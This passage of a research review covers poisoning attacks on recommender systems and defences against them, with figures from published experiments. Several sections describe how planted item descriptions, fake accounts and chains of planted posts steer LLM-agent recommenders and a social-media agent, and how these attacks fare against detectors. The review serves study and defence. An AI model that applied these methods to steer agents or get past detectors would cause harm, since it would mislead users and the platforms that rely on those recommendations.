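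Both parts of the attack mattered. For albums on AgentCF, the full attack reached 37% of users. The rewritten description reached 13% when the fake accounts made random choices, and planned choices reached 7% with the original description. Hao and colleagues write that the planned choices mattered more in most settings. At the top-20 level, however, the choices mattered more in the three film comparisons and the description mattered more in the three album comparisons.

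To test how much the spread through items contributes, Hao and colleagues also built versions of the three recommenders in which items keep fixed descriptions, so false material can't pass from one user to another through an item's notes. The attack's share fell from 37–55% to 15–28% for albums but hardly changed for films. The spread through items therefore seems to explain much of the effect for albums but very little for films, where the description and fake accounts worked without it.

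The attack also weakened in a larger population. With five fake accounts among 500 users, the 1% budget common in this field, it reached an average of 12.4% of users across the three album recommenders. That is about 62 people out of 500, compared with 46 out of 100 in the smaller population. The 12.4% share was twice DrunkAgent's but below the 20% expected from random ordering.

Hao and colleagues tried four defences, again for albums. Without a defence, the attack reached an average of 46% of users.

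| Defence | What it examines | Users reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudar | Suspicious groups of accounts | 32% |
| A-MemGuard | The agents' memory | 23% |
| ONION | Unusual words in the text | 22% |
| TrustRAG | Retrieved text and the model's output | 14% |

The attack gave Fraudar little data to analyse, since it involves only five accounts and about 30 choices. TrustRAG did best, which suggests that a platform should check text when it enters the agents' notes or when the model is about to use it. The attack stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapted to them.

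### How the pattern of links affects the spread

Hu and colleagues at Oxford and Amazon varied how many items each AgentCF user deals with per turn and how many films the 100 users share. Both affect how often agents meet. If a quarter of items carry a false claim, a user who sees one item per turn has a 25% chance of seeing the claim. With three items, the chance is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. But a user who sees more items also sees more items without the claim, and the model may drop the claim when it next rewrites the notes. Hu and colleagues compare this to an infection that gives no immunity, so people can catch it again after they recover.

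The researchers corrupted a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents, then counted how many of the remaining agents picked up a planted idea, such as an obscure theatrical genre. The next table covers two attacks, one that spreads misinformation from the corrupted agents and one that plants it in films that link many users. Each cell gives the share of agents affected, first without and then with a defence designed for networks of agents.

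| Items per turn | Films | Misinformation: users | Misinformation: films | Well-connected films: users | Well-connected films: films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 32% → 3% | 57% → 60% | 50% → 36% | 28% → 13% |
| 2 | 100 | 32% → 6% | 63% → 47% | 65% → 50% | 74% → 53% |
| 3 | 100 | 30% → 5% | 75% → 50% | 68% → 33% | 82% → 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 22% → 4% | 48% → 43% | 66% → 29% | 71% → 19% |
| 2 | 50 | 30% → 11% | 77% → 56% | 59% → 33% | 87% → 77% |

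More contact clearly increased the contamination of films, but users often recovered. With the misinformation attack, tripling the number of items per turn left the share of affected users almost unchanged. The defence in those columns, G-Safeguard, learns from labelled attacks to recognise corrupted agents and then cuts their outgoing links. It protected users well in every setting but did almost nothing for films when contacts were few. Another defence, BlindGuard, learns only from normal behaviour, so it needs no examples of attacks. It gave less protection, especially to films, which differ so much in how many users they interact with that unusual behaviour is hard to define.

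The spread of false text also depended on where it entered. Text placed in items contaminated users directly and then spread back to other items. Text placed in users' notes reached items but spread poorly to other users, who were two steps away. This suggests that platforms should prioritise checking sellers' text, which is also the easiest source to falsify.

These experiments measure contamination, such as mentions of an obscure genre in an agent's notes. They don't measure promotion, and a contaminated agent doesn't necessarily recommend a particular film more often. The attackers also had far more power than a seller would, since they controlled a quarter of all agents and could replace some agents' instructions. The results are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how far a real campaign would spread.

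### When the platform's own rule amplifies planted posts

An attacker may be able to steer a single agent without any help from other agents. In Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, the victim is an agent that manages a person's social media account, reading the feed and liking posts. The recommender is a conventional one, taken from a social media simulator called OASIS. It scores post *p* for user *u* as

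score(u,p) = sim(u,p) × (1 + average similarity of p to the last five liked posts).

The first factor, sim(u,p), compares the post with the user's profile. The second is higher for posts that resemble what the user has recently liked. The attacker, who knows the profile, plants a series of posts. The first posts match the profile closely and later ones match it less and less, but each resembles the one before it.

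Suppose the last ordinary post to make the list of candidates has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted post has 0.75, so the planted post is left out at first. The agent then likes several earlier posts in the chain, which have a similarity of 0.85 to the profile. If the planted post has a similarity of 0.95 to those liked posts, it scores 0.75 × (1 + 0.95) = 1.46. The ordinary post's similarity to them is lower, about 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so it scores 0.80 × (1 + 0.68) = 1.34 and the planted post replaces it.

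The chain can't move away from the profile indefinitely. If neighbouring posts are almost identical, a planted post with similarity *x* scores about 2x. An ordinary post at the threshold *s* scores s(1 + sx), assuming that ordinary posts are scattered evenly around the profile. Setting the two equal gives

x = s / (2 − s²).

With s at 0.80, the lowest possible similarity is 0.59. Below that, the reward for resembling earlier likes can't make up for the poor match.

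Xing and colleagues simulated 50 users, one at a time, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones in five stages. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw ten posts drawn at random from the 100 with the highest scores. On average, posts from the final stage first filled half the feed between rounds 179 and 247, depending on the language model. Between 48 and 69 of the planted posts became candidates even though their match to the profile would not have qualified them on its own, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of them. In a further test with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can act on a person's accounts, planted posts again took up a large part of the feed.

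The chain was less essential than the theory suggests. When the attacker planted only final-stage posts, 40 of the 50 users still saw some of them, compared with all 50 when the attacker added the earlier stages. The simulation removed each post once the agent had liked it, so some planted posts may have ranked higher simply because better matches were gone. Planted posts made up 9% of all posts on the simulated platform, and the attacker wrote them for one person. On a large network, one person's feed draws on far more competing posts.

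A platform can weaken the effect by changing its formula. When Xing and colleagues gave past likes more weight, later stages appeared sooner, so a lower weight should delay them. Counting the last 10 or 20 likes instead of five also delayed the later stages slightly, because posts from the start of the chain stayed in the history longer. Either change would make the feed slower to respond when a user's interests really change.

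### Which language models the experiments used

| Source | Models |
|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini as the recommender; GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Gemini 2.5 as the attacker's writer |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, with other models in a smaller test |
| *GuardAgent* | GPT-5 as the detector, with Qwen 3 for comparison |
| Qian | Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and GPT-4V |
| Xing and colleagues | GPT-5.4 in three sizes, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B; DeepSeek v4 Flash in OpenClaw |

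None of these experiments tested the leading models of autumn 2026, and GPT-4V and GPT-4o-mini are several generations old. Hu and colleagues found that recommenders built on newer models were harder to contaminate. They suggest that newer models have more world knowledge and so correct false claims more often when rewriting their notes.

That advantage may not extend to attacks that contain nothing obviously false. In Xing and colleagues' tests, the planted posts contained no commands for the model to refuse. GPT-5.4 liked 7% to 11% of them, depending on their style, compared with 6% of the ordinary posts that best matched the profile.

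Better models also help attackers write more effective descriptions. For albums on AgentCF, Virus Cascade reached 15% of users when Llama 3 wrote the description and 37% when GPT-4o did, with the recommender unchanged.

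## Laboratory tests of defences for interaction data and for combined sources

The defences described so far for pictures, descriptions and agents' notes inspect content. Fake accounts need other measures, because each of their records can look ordinary on its own. A platform can make false records harder to create, filter out suspicious accounts before training, train the model so that the remaining false records have less effect, and repair the model after discovering an attack. Nearly all the experiments test filtering or changes to training.

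### Raising the price of a false record

At the 12 cents quoted earlier for an Amazon account, 60 fake accounts cost about $7, so phone confirmation does little to deter an attack of that size. Counting only purchases makes the attack much more expensive. Suppose each account needs 50 records. A seller who buys their own $20 product loses only the marketplace's commission, perhaps $3. The other 49 items are filler that makes the profile look normal, and they come from other sellers. At $10 each, they would cost 60 × 49 × $10 = $29,400, which is nearly all the expense. Shorter profiles would cost less but have fewer items in common with genuine users.

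Rate limits delay an attack instead of making it more expensive. If a new account can contribute five records a day, building a profile of 50 records takes ten days, which gives the platform time to examine it. Both measures also slow the system's learning about honest newcomers, much as Resnick and Sami's influence limits do. Experiments seldom model these effects directly. Instead, they use an assumed attack budget to represent whatever barriers the platform has.

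### Detecting fake accounts

The simplest detectors calculate statistics for each profile. Genuine users tend to rate well-liked films above poor ones, whereas the filler ratings in a random attack are unrelated to each film's average rating. In an average attack, the filler ratings follow these averages, but may do so more closely than any real person's ratings would. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one detector that uses three such statistics, based on how a profile's filler items divide among the highest, lowest and average scores.

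A supervised detector learns from accounts already labelled as genuine or fake. TSA-TF, a detector in the survey by Wang and colleagues, first looks for items with suspicious ratings. It then classifies the accounts that gave those ratings, using four features drawn from rating patterns and trust relationships. Without labels, a platform can group accounts by similarity and examine any group that differs greatly from the rest. Some detectors of this type also use the popularity of the items each account chose.

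Graph-based detectors examine the relations between accounts. NFGCN-TIA links users who rated the same items, removes links that look typical, and applies a graph neural network to the rest. In a hypothetical catalogue of 3,500 equally popular films, two people who each rated 50 would share 50 × 50 / 3,500 = 0.7 films on average. Two fake accounts that rated the same target film and the same ten selected films share at least 11. In practice, genuine users share more than 0.7 films on average because they concentrate on popular ones, so the detector has to allow for popularity.

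An attacker can avoid large overlaps by varying the filler items, as Huang and colleagues' attack does, but every account in a direct promotion attack still has to interact with the target. Group detectors use this. GSD divides each item's rating history into fixed intervals and treats the accounts that rated it in the same interval as a possible group. It then uses clustering to separate the more suspicious groups. Sixty top ratings in two days for a film that normally receives one a week would stand out, even if every account looked normal. However, an award or a television appearance could cause the same burst, and an attacker can avoid a burst by spreading the ratings over months.

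Training data is a larger obstacle for supervised detectors. Researchers usually create the fake profiles themselves and so know which accounts to label, whereas the operators of a live platform know only about the attackers they have caught. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and detections in recommender systems*, criticise existing defences for rarely dealing with real, unlabelled data. One detector in the 2024 survey, PDR, allows for wrong labels and adjusts its initial assumptions as it learns, but it still needs some starting information about which accounts are suspicious.

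### How many alarms are right

Even a seemingly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fake accounts are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones would raise 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. For at least half to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of genuine accounts.

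Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged accounts. Closing them all would shut out 4,950 genuine users. Leaving their records out of training is less drastic, and it reduces the share of fake accounts in the training data from 1% to 0.1%. However, a statistical detector is more likely to flag genuine users who have unusual tastes, are very active or are new, so the recommender would learn less about them.

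*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* reports some of this loss in tests of GraphRfi, a graph-based detector, with matrix factorisation. On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, adding the detector when there was no attack reduced the share of users' held-out choices that appeared in the top 20 from 11.4% to 10.4%. On Yelp business reviews, the loss was negligible (3.76% to 3.73%).

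### Adversarial training of the model's parameters

Adversarial training doesn't require the platform to identify any fake accounts. The usual version for recommenders, Adversarial Personalised Ranking (APR), works much like UAT-MC, but it disturbs the learned user and item vectors instead of those for pictures and text. If Θ stands for the user and item vectors and L for the ordinary training error, it minimises

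L(Θ) + λL(Θ + Δ),

where Δ is the change, no longer than ε, that increases the error most. The weight λ sets how much the disturbed version counts. Since poisoning does its damage by shifting these vectors, a model that tolerates shifts should be harder to poison.

One value of ε doesn't suit every user, because users with longer vectors can tolerate larger disturbances. A user with vector p prefers item i to item j by p · (q(i) − q(j)), which is at most the length of p times the length of q(i) − q(j). Moving p by ε in the worst direction reduces this preference by ε times the length of q(i) − q(j). If ε is larger than the length of p, the disturbance can therefore reverse every preference the user has, and training against it teaches the model nothing useful about that user.

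PamaCF, the defence proposed in the same paper, adjusts the disturbance for each user. It multiplies a common size ρ by a coefficient between 0 and 1:

c(u) = sigmoid((length of u's vector − average length) / average length).

When ρ is 0.9, the disturbance is 0.45 for a user whose vector has average length, 0.66 for a user whose vector is twice that length, and 0.34 for a user whose vector is half that length.

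The theory behind PamaCF uses a much simpler recommender with one item and users who either like or dislike it. Their vectors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around one of two opposite points. Let η be the size of each training step and ū the average user vector. If the vectors are tightly clustered and

ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖) / (ηλ),

then the next round of adversarial training leaves fewer errors than the next round of ordinary training, with or without fake users. There are also upper and lower bounds on how much each round reduces the error. Both increase with

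(1 + λ) / (1 − ηλε/‖u‖).

The denominator is 0.5 when ηλε is half the length of the user's vector, and 0.2 when ηλε is four-fifths of that length. A larger disturbance therefore improves both bounds until the disturbance reaches the user's limit.

Unlike PORE's guarantee, these bounds concern the progress of training and don't certify how much damage an attacker can do. Part of the predicted advantage may come from faster training, because the factor 1 + λ has the same effect as taking larger steps, and the theorem compares the two methods after the same number of rounds.

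### What PamaCF achieved

The attacks in these experiments promoted unpopular items in Gowalla, Yelp and a set of news articles called MIND. Without an attack, none of the target items appeared in anyone's top 50. The next table shows how many users per 100,000 were recommended a given target when the recommender used matrix factorisation.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | GraphRfi | APR | PamaCF |
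|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 148 | 159 | 201 | 70 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 120 | 154 | 184 | 64 |
| Gowalla, Huang and colleagues' attack | 201 | 174 | 34 | 21 |
| Gowalla, RevAdv | 246 | 206 | 261 | 79 |
| Yelp, Huang and colleagues' attack | 223 | 200 | 185 | 135 |
| Yelp, RevAdv | 153 | 129 | 98 | 45 |
| MIND, bandwagon | 169 | 189 | 68 | 16 |

PamaCF reduced the targets' audience by 39% to 100% compared with no defence, in all eleven combinations of dataset and attack. APR did worse than no defence against three of the four attacks on Gowalla, although these differences are within the variation between runs. In the paper's table, GraphRfi had almost no effect on random attacks, although the paper states that it defends well against attacks similar to the random ones it was trained on.

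PamaCF's average advantage over the best alternative should be read with care, because the paper gives it as 44.92% in one place and 49.92% in another, while the eleven improvements in its table average 48.9%. The attacks were also weak to begin with, reaching at most about 0.25% of users.

PamaCF also made recommendations more accurate when there was no attack. NDCG at 20 rose by 53% on Gowalla, 11% on Yelp and 8% on MIND. The Gowalla gain looks inflated, because the undefended model's NDCG was higher under two of the attacks (8.2) than on clean data (7.2), which suggests that model wasn't trained as well as it could have been. APR achieved most of the same gain on Gowalla, with an NDCG of 10.7 against PamaCF's 10.9.

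Another approach gives less weight to records that the model fits poorly, assuming that they are mistakes. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes several such methods, some of which discard the records altogether. StDenoise, which also tries to clean noisy records, often helped the attacker in the PamaCF experiments. On Yelp, the RevAdv attack reached 331 users in every 100,000 with StDenoise and 153 without it. A plausible reason is that many fake accounts repeating the same choice look like a consistent pattern, while a genuine user's unusual choice looks like noise.

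### Fighting false users with artificial ones

In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), Wu and colleagues proposed adversarial poisoning training (APT), which changes the data instead of the vectors. The platform adds artificial users designed to reduce the model's error on the available ratings. These users should offset some of the distortion that an attacker's fake users cause in the model's predictions. However, the available ratings may already include false ones, and APT can't tell which they are.

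Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD), from Wang and colleagues, fills in missing ratings for existing users. It trains three recommenders together, each using extra ratings on which the other two agree. Suppose two of them predict that Ana would give a film 3.8 and 4.1 stars. Both predictions round to 4, so the third is trained on 4 as an extra rating from Ana. The platform uses one of the three for its recommendations.

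The extra ratings dilute the false ones. MovieLens-100k has 100,000 ratings from 943 users, and about 1.5 million cells of its table are empty. If 28 fake users each add 106 ratings, nearly 3% of all ratings are false. If two recommenders agree on ratings for half of the empty cells, adding those ratings lowers the share to about 0.35%. The extra ratings depend on the models that produce them, though, so if the attack has already misled two recommenders about the target, they will agree on a high rating and pass it on to the third.

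The tests assumed that the attacker had 40% of the genuine data and added fake users equal to 3% of the total. The table shows the share of users whose top 50 included an unpopular target film. "Ordinary" means standard adversarial training of the parameters.

| Attack | MovieLens-100k: none / ordinary / TCD | MovieLens-1M: none / ordinary / TCD |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 21.0% / 30.5% / 0.1% | 94.9% / 95.5% / 3.2% |
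| Fang, Gong and Liu's attack | 41.5% / 51.5% / 0.2% | 94.9% / 95.0% / 2.9% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 83.0% / 88.6% / 0.3% | 97.4% / 97.3% / 14.4% |
| GCoAttack | 98.7% / 98.2% / 0.7% | 99.8% / 99.7% / 86.4% |

These hit ratios are hundreds of times higher than those in the PamaCF tests. The targets had fewer than five genuine ratings, and on MovieLens-1M about 180 fake users gave them the highest rating. A recommender that predicts ratings will then predict that nearly everyone would rate the targets very highly. Requiring a minimum number of ratings from established accounts might have prevented much of this.

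TCD stopped most of the attacks and on average reduced their effect by more than 88% for randomly chosen films and 82% for unpopular ones. It also improved ordinary recommendations. On MovieLens-100k, the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top 50 rose from about 24% to 32%.

The last row of the table is the most informative because Wang and colleagues designed GCoAttack to defeat TCD. The attack improves its fake profiles against a model that is training with TCD at the same time. On MovieLens-1M, it still reached 86% of users. For randomly chosen films, it reached more users with TCD (37%) than without it (27% to 30%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses). TCD withstood the attack on the smaller dataset, where it used every rating that two models agreed on. On MovieLens-1M, it used only a fifth of these ratings to save time, which may explain part of the failure.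 Using more would require more computation, and TCD already needs about three times as much as a single model.

The PamaCF tests included no attack designed to get past PamaCF, so it isn't clear that it would fare better against one. It is also unclear from these results what happens with very small attacks. *IndirectAD* used only ten fake accounts, and its discussion of countermeasures leaves open whether robust training would stop such an attack.

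### Repairing the model after an attack

Once a platform has identified fake accounts, it can delete their records and retrain its model. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning, which adjusts the trained model to behave as if it had never been trained on the deleted records.

*Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied recommenders that produce an item's identifier one code at a time. Related items share codes, so two similar lamps might have the identifiers 12–7–3 and 12–7–8. The model scores an item by multiplying the probabilities of its codes. If the first lamp's codes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, its score is 0.10. The second lamp has the same first two codes, so if its last code has a probability of 0.3, its score is 0.06.

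Suppose fake accounts promoted the first lamp, and unlearning halves the probability of code 12. This lowers the first lamp's score to 0.05, as intended, but it also lowers the second lamp's score to 0.03, although nobody manipulated that lamp. Average accuracy over the whole catalogue can hide such damage. Lubitzsch and colleagues found methods that looked nearly as good as retraining overall but did much worse on items that share a first code with the promoted one.

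Their method, NAU, combines four aims in one training objective. It keeps predictions accurate on the remaining data, makes the deleted choices less likely, stops promoted items from outranking items that genuine users chose, and maintains the total probability of items similar to the promoted one. The promoted item should end up with the probability a retrained model would give it, which is usually above zero because some users may really want it.

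Lubitzsch and colleagues tested this on Amazon beauty, sports and toy products after a bandwagon attack with 1% fake users. For beauty products, a retrained model recommended the promoted item to 0.07% of users, and the poisoned model's rate differed from that by 0.90 percentage points on average. Further training on clean data alone reduced this gap only to 0.77 points. For toys, it widened the gap from 0.22 to 0.82 points. NAU moved the promoted items' recommendation rates back towards those of the retrained model and kept more than 95% of that model's accuracy, in about a thousandth of the time.

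The platform has to know which records to delete. With the detector from the base-rate example, 100 of the 1,000 fake accounts would stay in the data, and 85% of the accounts marked for unlearning would belong to real people. *Obliviate* (2026) makes the ideal case explicit by treating the training data as a mixture of genuine and false records:

P(mix) = (1 − ε)P(true) + εP(noise).

Here ε is the share of false records. Deleting all of them leaves only P(true), so the best model for the remaining data is the one the platform would have had without the attack. The false records in this analysis are choices to which the model assigns a very low probability for the user. A real attacker would choose less conspicuous ones, and an incomplete deletion would leave part of the noise.

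Accuracy alone doesn't show whether unlearning has removed an attack. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on poisoned image classifiers and found that several methods restored accuracy but left the attack working. With two of them, the attack still succeeded nearly every time. Recommenders may behave differently, but a platform should at least measure how often the repaired model recommends the promoted item.

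### Extra data as protection

Mobasher, Burke and colleagues found in 2007 that hybrid recommenders, which add information about the items to the ratings, resisted profile injection better than recommenders that used ratings alone. Suppose a system gives ratings and content equal weight when it scores the similarity of two films. A segment attack raises the rating similarity between an obscure film and a popular horror film from 0.1 to 0.9. If their content similarity is 0.1, the combined score rises only to 0.5. A seller who can also change the obscure film's genre and description could raise the combined score to 0.9. As in the three-signal example, the protection depends on the attacker being unable to write to the added source.

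Later methods use many other kinds of data in training. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes GDMSR, which learns how reliable each social tie is and keeps the informative ones, and Conde, which connects videos through topics in their captions and comments. KRDN uses a knowledge graph and prunes both the graph's facts and the interaction records. These systems mostly address noise in general, and StDenoise's results suggest that withstanding accidental errors is weak evidence that a system can withstand an attacker.

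The PamaCF experiments allow a more direct comparison on MIND, where items are news articles. LLM4Dec, a detector based on a language model's general knowledge, reduced the bandwagon attack's reach from 169 to 83 users in every 100,000 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Using interaction records alone, APR reduced it to 68 and PamaCF to 16. On this dataset, better training protected the recommender more than the extra knowledge did. Combining the two might work even better, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

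Some detectors use the added data only to judge accounts. Because the data doesn't influence the rankings directly, it doesn't give sellers a new way to raise an item's score. QADetection looks for ratings that don't fit a user's attributes, and PITA compares the links between users' behaviour with the attributes of the items. These detectors still rely on the attributes being true, and a fake account can state whatever age or occupation suits its ratings.

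### Checking one source against another

A consistency check looks for conflicts between data sources. SDRS and MMD, two detectors in the same survey, compare the opinion in a review with the reviewer's score. A crude fake account might combine five stars with a copied complaint about a different product. The check also flags honest users who write sarcastically or give a good product one star because it arrived late.

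Suppose the platform in the earlier base-rate example adds a second detector, which examines reviews. It also catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first detector. If the platform acts only on accounts that both detectors flag, it acts on 810 fake accounts and about 248 genuine ones. This means 77% of the accounts it acts on are fake, up from 15% with the first detector alone.

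If the attacker has a language model write reviews that match the ratings, the second detector flags fake accounts no more often than genuine ones. A platform that acts only when both detectors raise an alarm catches just 45 of the 1,000 fake accounts, and the share of alarms that are correct drops back to 15%. Acting when either detector raises an alarm would catch 905, barely more than the first detector alone, but would nearly double the false alarms to about 9,650. Under both rules, the platform would do better without the second source.

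Agent4SR and VENOMREC show that such coordination is already possible. A more useful check would compare a suspect source with records that the platform creates itself, such as payments, deliveries and returns. For instance, a product with an average of 4.9 stars and a return rate of 30% is worth investigating. An attacker could lower the return rate by buying the product many times and keeping it, but would have to pay for every order. This check can't help a free video service, where viewing leaves no payment or delivery to compare with.

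## Whether laboratory results hold on replication and on live platforms

Most results come from the people who designed the attack or defence being tested. They also chose the dataset, the target items and the rival methods, so they could easily favour their own work without meaning to. A few researchers have rerun older attacks under new conditions, and even fewer have tried attacks on live platforms.

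### An error in the early computed attacks

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, re-examined four attacks that compute fake profiles with gradients, including the 2016 attack on matrix factorisation and the two by Fang and colleagues. Such an attacker needs to know how a small change in the false data X̂ affects L, a measure of how far the attack still falls short. The false data acts partly through the trained parameters θ*, so the gradient has two parts:

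dL/dX̂ = ∂L/∂X̂ + (∂L/∂θ*) × (dθ*/dX̂).

The first part holds the parameters fixed, and the second accounts for how retraining changes them. According to Tang and colleagues, all four attacks left out the second part. For example, the 2016 attack calculates how a fake rating changes an item's vector but keeps every user's vector fixed, although retraining changes those too. If a fake rating raised the target's score by 0.10 through the item's vector but lowered it by 0.15 through the users' vectors, the attacker would count only the increase and add the rating, lowering the score by 0.05 overall.

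Calculating the exact gradient takes a lot of memory and computation, because the attacker has to store the surrogate's parameters after every training step and work backwards through them all. Tang and colleagues first tried it on artificial data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, attacking the same model they had used for planning. Working back through all 100 training steps gave a hit ratio at 10 of 56.8%, compared with 36.8% for the last five steps alone. But with a neural surrogate called ItemAE, some shortcuts did better than the exact gradient.

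They then added 131 fake users, 1% of the genuine total, to the Gowalla data and trained six recommenders from scratch on the result. The four earlier papers had tested each attack only on the model used to plan it. The table shows the share of users whose top 50 included at least one of five target venues, before and after an attack planned with matrix factorisation.

| Recommender | Targets among the most popular 5% of venues | Targets among the least popular half |
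|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 10.1% → 14.1% | 0.05% → 1.8% |
| ItemAE | 10.4% → 12.7% | 0.05% → 1.4% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.8% → 12.5% | 0.2% → 1.8% |
| Mult-VAE (neural) | 9.6% → 16.8% | 0.3% → 1.1% |
| CML (distance between vectors) | 11.6% → 16.0% | 0.2% → 1.7% |
| Item-based neighbourhood method | 15.0% → 25.5% | 0.7% → 1.9% |

The improved attack worked on all six models, and attacks using the older calculation did much worse in most cases. For ItemAE, though, correcting the older calculation by adding the missing part rarely helped against other models.

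Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote. This holds for five of the six models when the effect is measured in percentage points, but in relative terms unpopular items gain more. Against matrix factorisation, the attack increased the unpopular targets' reach from about 7 users to 240, which might be very valuable to a seller of an unknown product. The experiment excluded venues with fewer than 15 check-ins, so it doesn't show how the attack would work for a new listing.

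### Which rankings have held up

The item-based method was the most affected in the table, although Lam and Riedl found such methods more resistant in 2004. Most of the other attacks that Tang and colleagues tried lost much of their strength against the item-based method. The 2004 finding therefore still holds for simple attacks, but a platform can't rely on it against an attacker who plans with a good surrogate model.

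The ranking of hand-built attacks by effectiveness varies between tests. *Reverse Attack* (2021), by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, compared three of them with the 2016 computed attack on two datasets and three matrix factorisation models. With 5% fake users, the ranking from weakest to strongest was the same in all six combinations of dataset and model: random, average, bandwagon and computed. The computed attack was well ahead. For one model on MovieLens-100k, the scores were 3.9%, 5.3%, 12.4% and 30.6% respectively. But in newer tests by Gu and colleagues, the average attack usually did worse than the random one. The advantage of computed attacks over hand-built ones has been more consistent, although the random attack beat PC-Attack in many of the PC-Attack paper's own tests.

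Results for defences vary at least as much. In the tests described earlier, ordinary adversarial training helped on some datasets but not others, and Triple Cooperative Defense failed on MovieLens-1M against an attack designed to defeat it.

If researchers all run the same code, such as the 15 attacks in the ARLib library from Wang and colleagues, a careless reimplementation can no longer make a rival attack look weak. They can still choose targets and budgets that favour their own method, and they may use the same name for different measures. For example, the formula for the hit ratio in *Reverse Attack* gives the share of places in recommendation lists that target items fill, not the share of users who see at least one target item.

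Independent replications from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. New papers mostly rerun older attacks as baselines for a new one, as *IndirectAD* does. These comparisons are useful, but researchers have little reason to tune the older attacks as carefully as their own.

### What the usual experiment leaves out

Researchers often choose target items at random, which gives a fair average but doesn't represent a seller who picks the product with the best prospects. Using several targets at once also changes the meaning of the result. If five targets each reach a different 1% of users, 5% of users see at least one, although no single product reached more than 1%. Public datasets are also biased, because researchers commonly remove the least active users and least popular items before they start.

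Most experiments also add the false data once and retrain once, whereas a real platform keeps receiving genuine data. Suppose a product has 5 genuine purchases and 60 false ones, which lead the system to recommend it to 10,000 people. If 1% buy it, the product gains 100 genuine purchases, which may keep it highly ranked even after the platform deletes the false ones. If almost nobody buys it and the platform records that people ignored the recommendation, the product may soon drop again. An experiment that retrains only once can't distinguish these outcomes, so it may understate or overstate what the seller gains.

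Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can know, and the answer depends on the platform. Tang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker can access the data, since Amazon reviews, Twitter follows and Quora votes were public. *Spattack* (2025), a study of attacks on federated recommenders, criticises earlier work for assuming that attackers have complete interaction histories, because in practice this data is often sparse, scattered or private.

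Tests of stealth have a similar weakness, because an attack that evades a detector built for older attacks may be easy to catch once the platform has seen it. The fake users in Tang and colleagues' experiment chose items of ordinary popularity, and their vectors didn't stand out in the model used to plan the attack. In Mult-VAE, however, their vectors formed a suspicious group. A platform might therefore catch more fake accounts by examining them with several models, although the evidence is a plot and includes no detection rate.

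### Live tests on individual histories

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) tested an attack on YouTube, Google search and Amazon in *Take This Personally*. The attack falsified one person's history without altering the recommendation model. When someone visited a web page the attacker controlled, the page made the browser send requests that the service recorded as the visitor's own views or searches. The service then personalised its results using the false history.

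| Service and accounts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, new accounts | A video from the chosen channel appears beside a test video | 100% |
| YouTube, 22 volunteers | A chosen video appears beside each of three videos the volunteer watches | 64% |
| Google, recent searches, new accounts | A page among the first ten results moves up | 44% |
| Google, recent searches, new accounts | A page from the second or third screen of results reaches the first | 28% |
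| Google, long-term history, new accounts | A page among the first ten moves up and stays up for 20 more searches | 17% |
| Google, long-term history, new accounts | A page from the second or third screen reaches the first and stays there for 20 more searches | Under 1% |
| Amazon, new accounts | A best-selling product appears among the homepage recommendations | About 78% |

Despite the 100% result on YouTube, the attack filled only two of the 20 to 40 suggestions beside a video, because only those two depended on the user's history. It also worked for a channel the researchers had just created, whose two videos had fewer than 70 views each. New accounts without the false history never saw those videos.

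The attack on YouTube tended to be weaker against users with long genuine viewing histories, as expected from the simulations with sparse data. There were exceptions, including a volunteer with almost 3,500 earlier views who saw a promoted video nearly 80% of the time. Of the Google promotions that had worked on new accounts, 97% of those based on recent searches and 78% of those based on long-term history also worked on ten volunteers' accounts.

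The effect of false recent searches lasted ten minutes or four further searches, whichever came first. Of 100 long-term promotions, 72 survived 60 additional searches. The researchers tried up to 25 sets of search terms for each page and kept the best, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower than in the table. On Amazon, obscure products were harder to promote than best-sellers, probably because few links connected them to other products.

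The paper by Xing and colleagues has no ethics section. Most tests used the researchers' own accounts, and the rest used volunteers' accounts. The researchers also kept the test of their new channel too small to make its videos popular with other people. They acknowledged that services could block this attack fairly easily, for example by accepting only requests that carry a token issued by the site. Services would then lose the data they collect from visits to other websites.

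*Your online interests-Pwned! A pollution attack against targeted advertising* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack in which a website's owner falsifies visitors' apparent interests so that an advertising exchange shows them higher-paying adverts. Imitating earlier visits to particular advertisers influenced up to 74% of the adverts shown, while imitating general interests influenced up to 12%.

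### Live tests on shared recommendations

In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) used false joint visits, like those in the earlier camera example, to attack lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed" on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Their tests changed what other people saw. On each service, they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating how the recommender worked and three weeks on the attack, using one computer and a subscription of about $10 a month.

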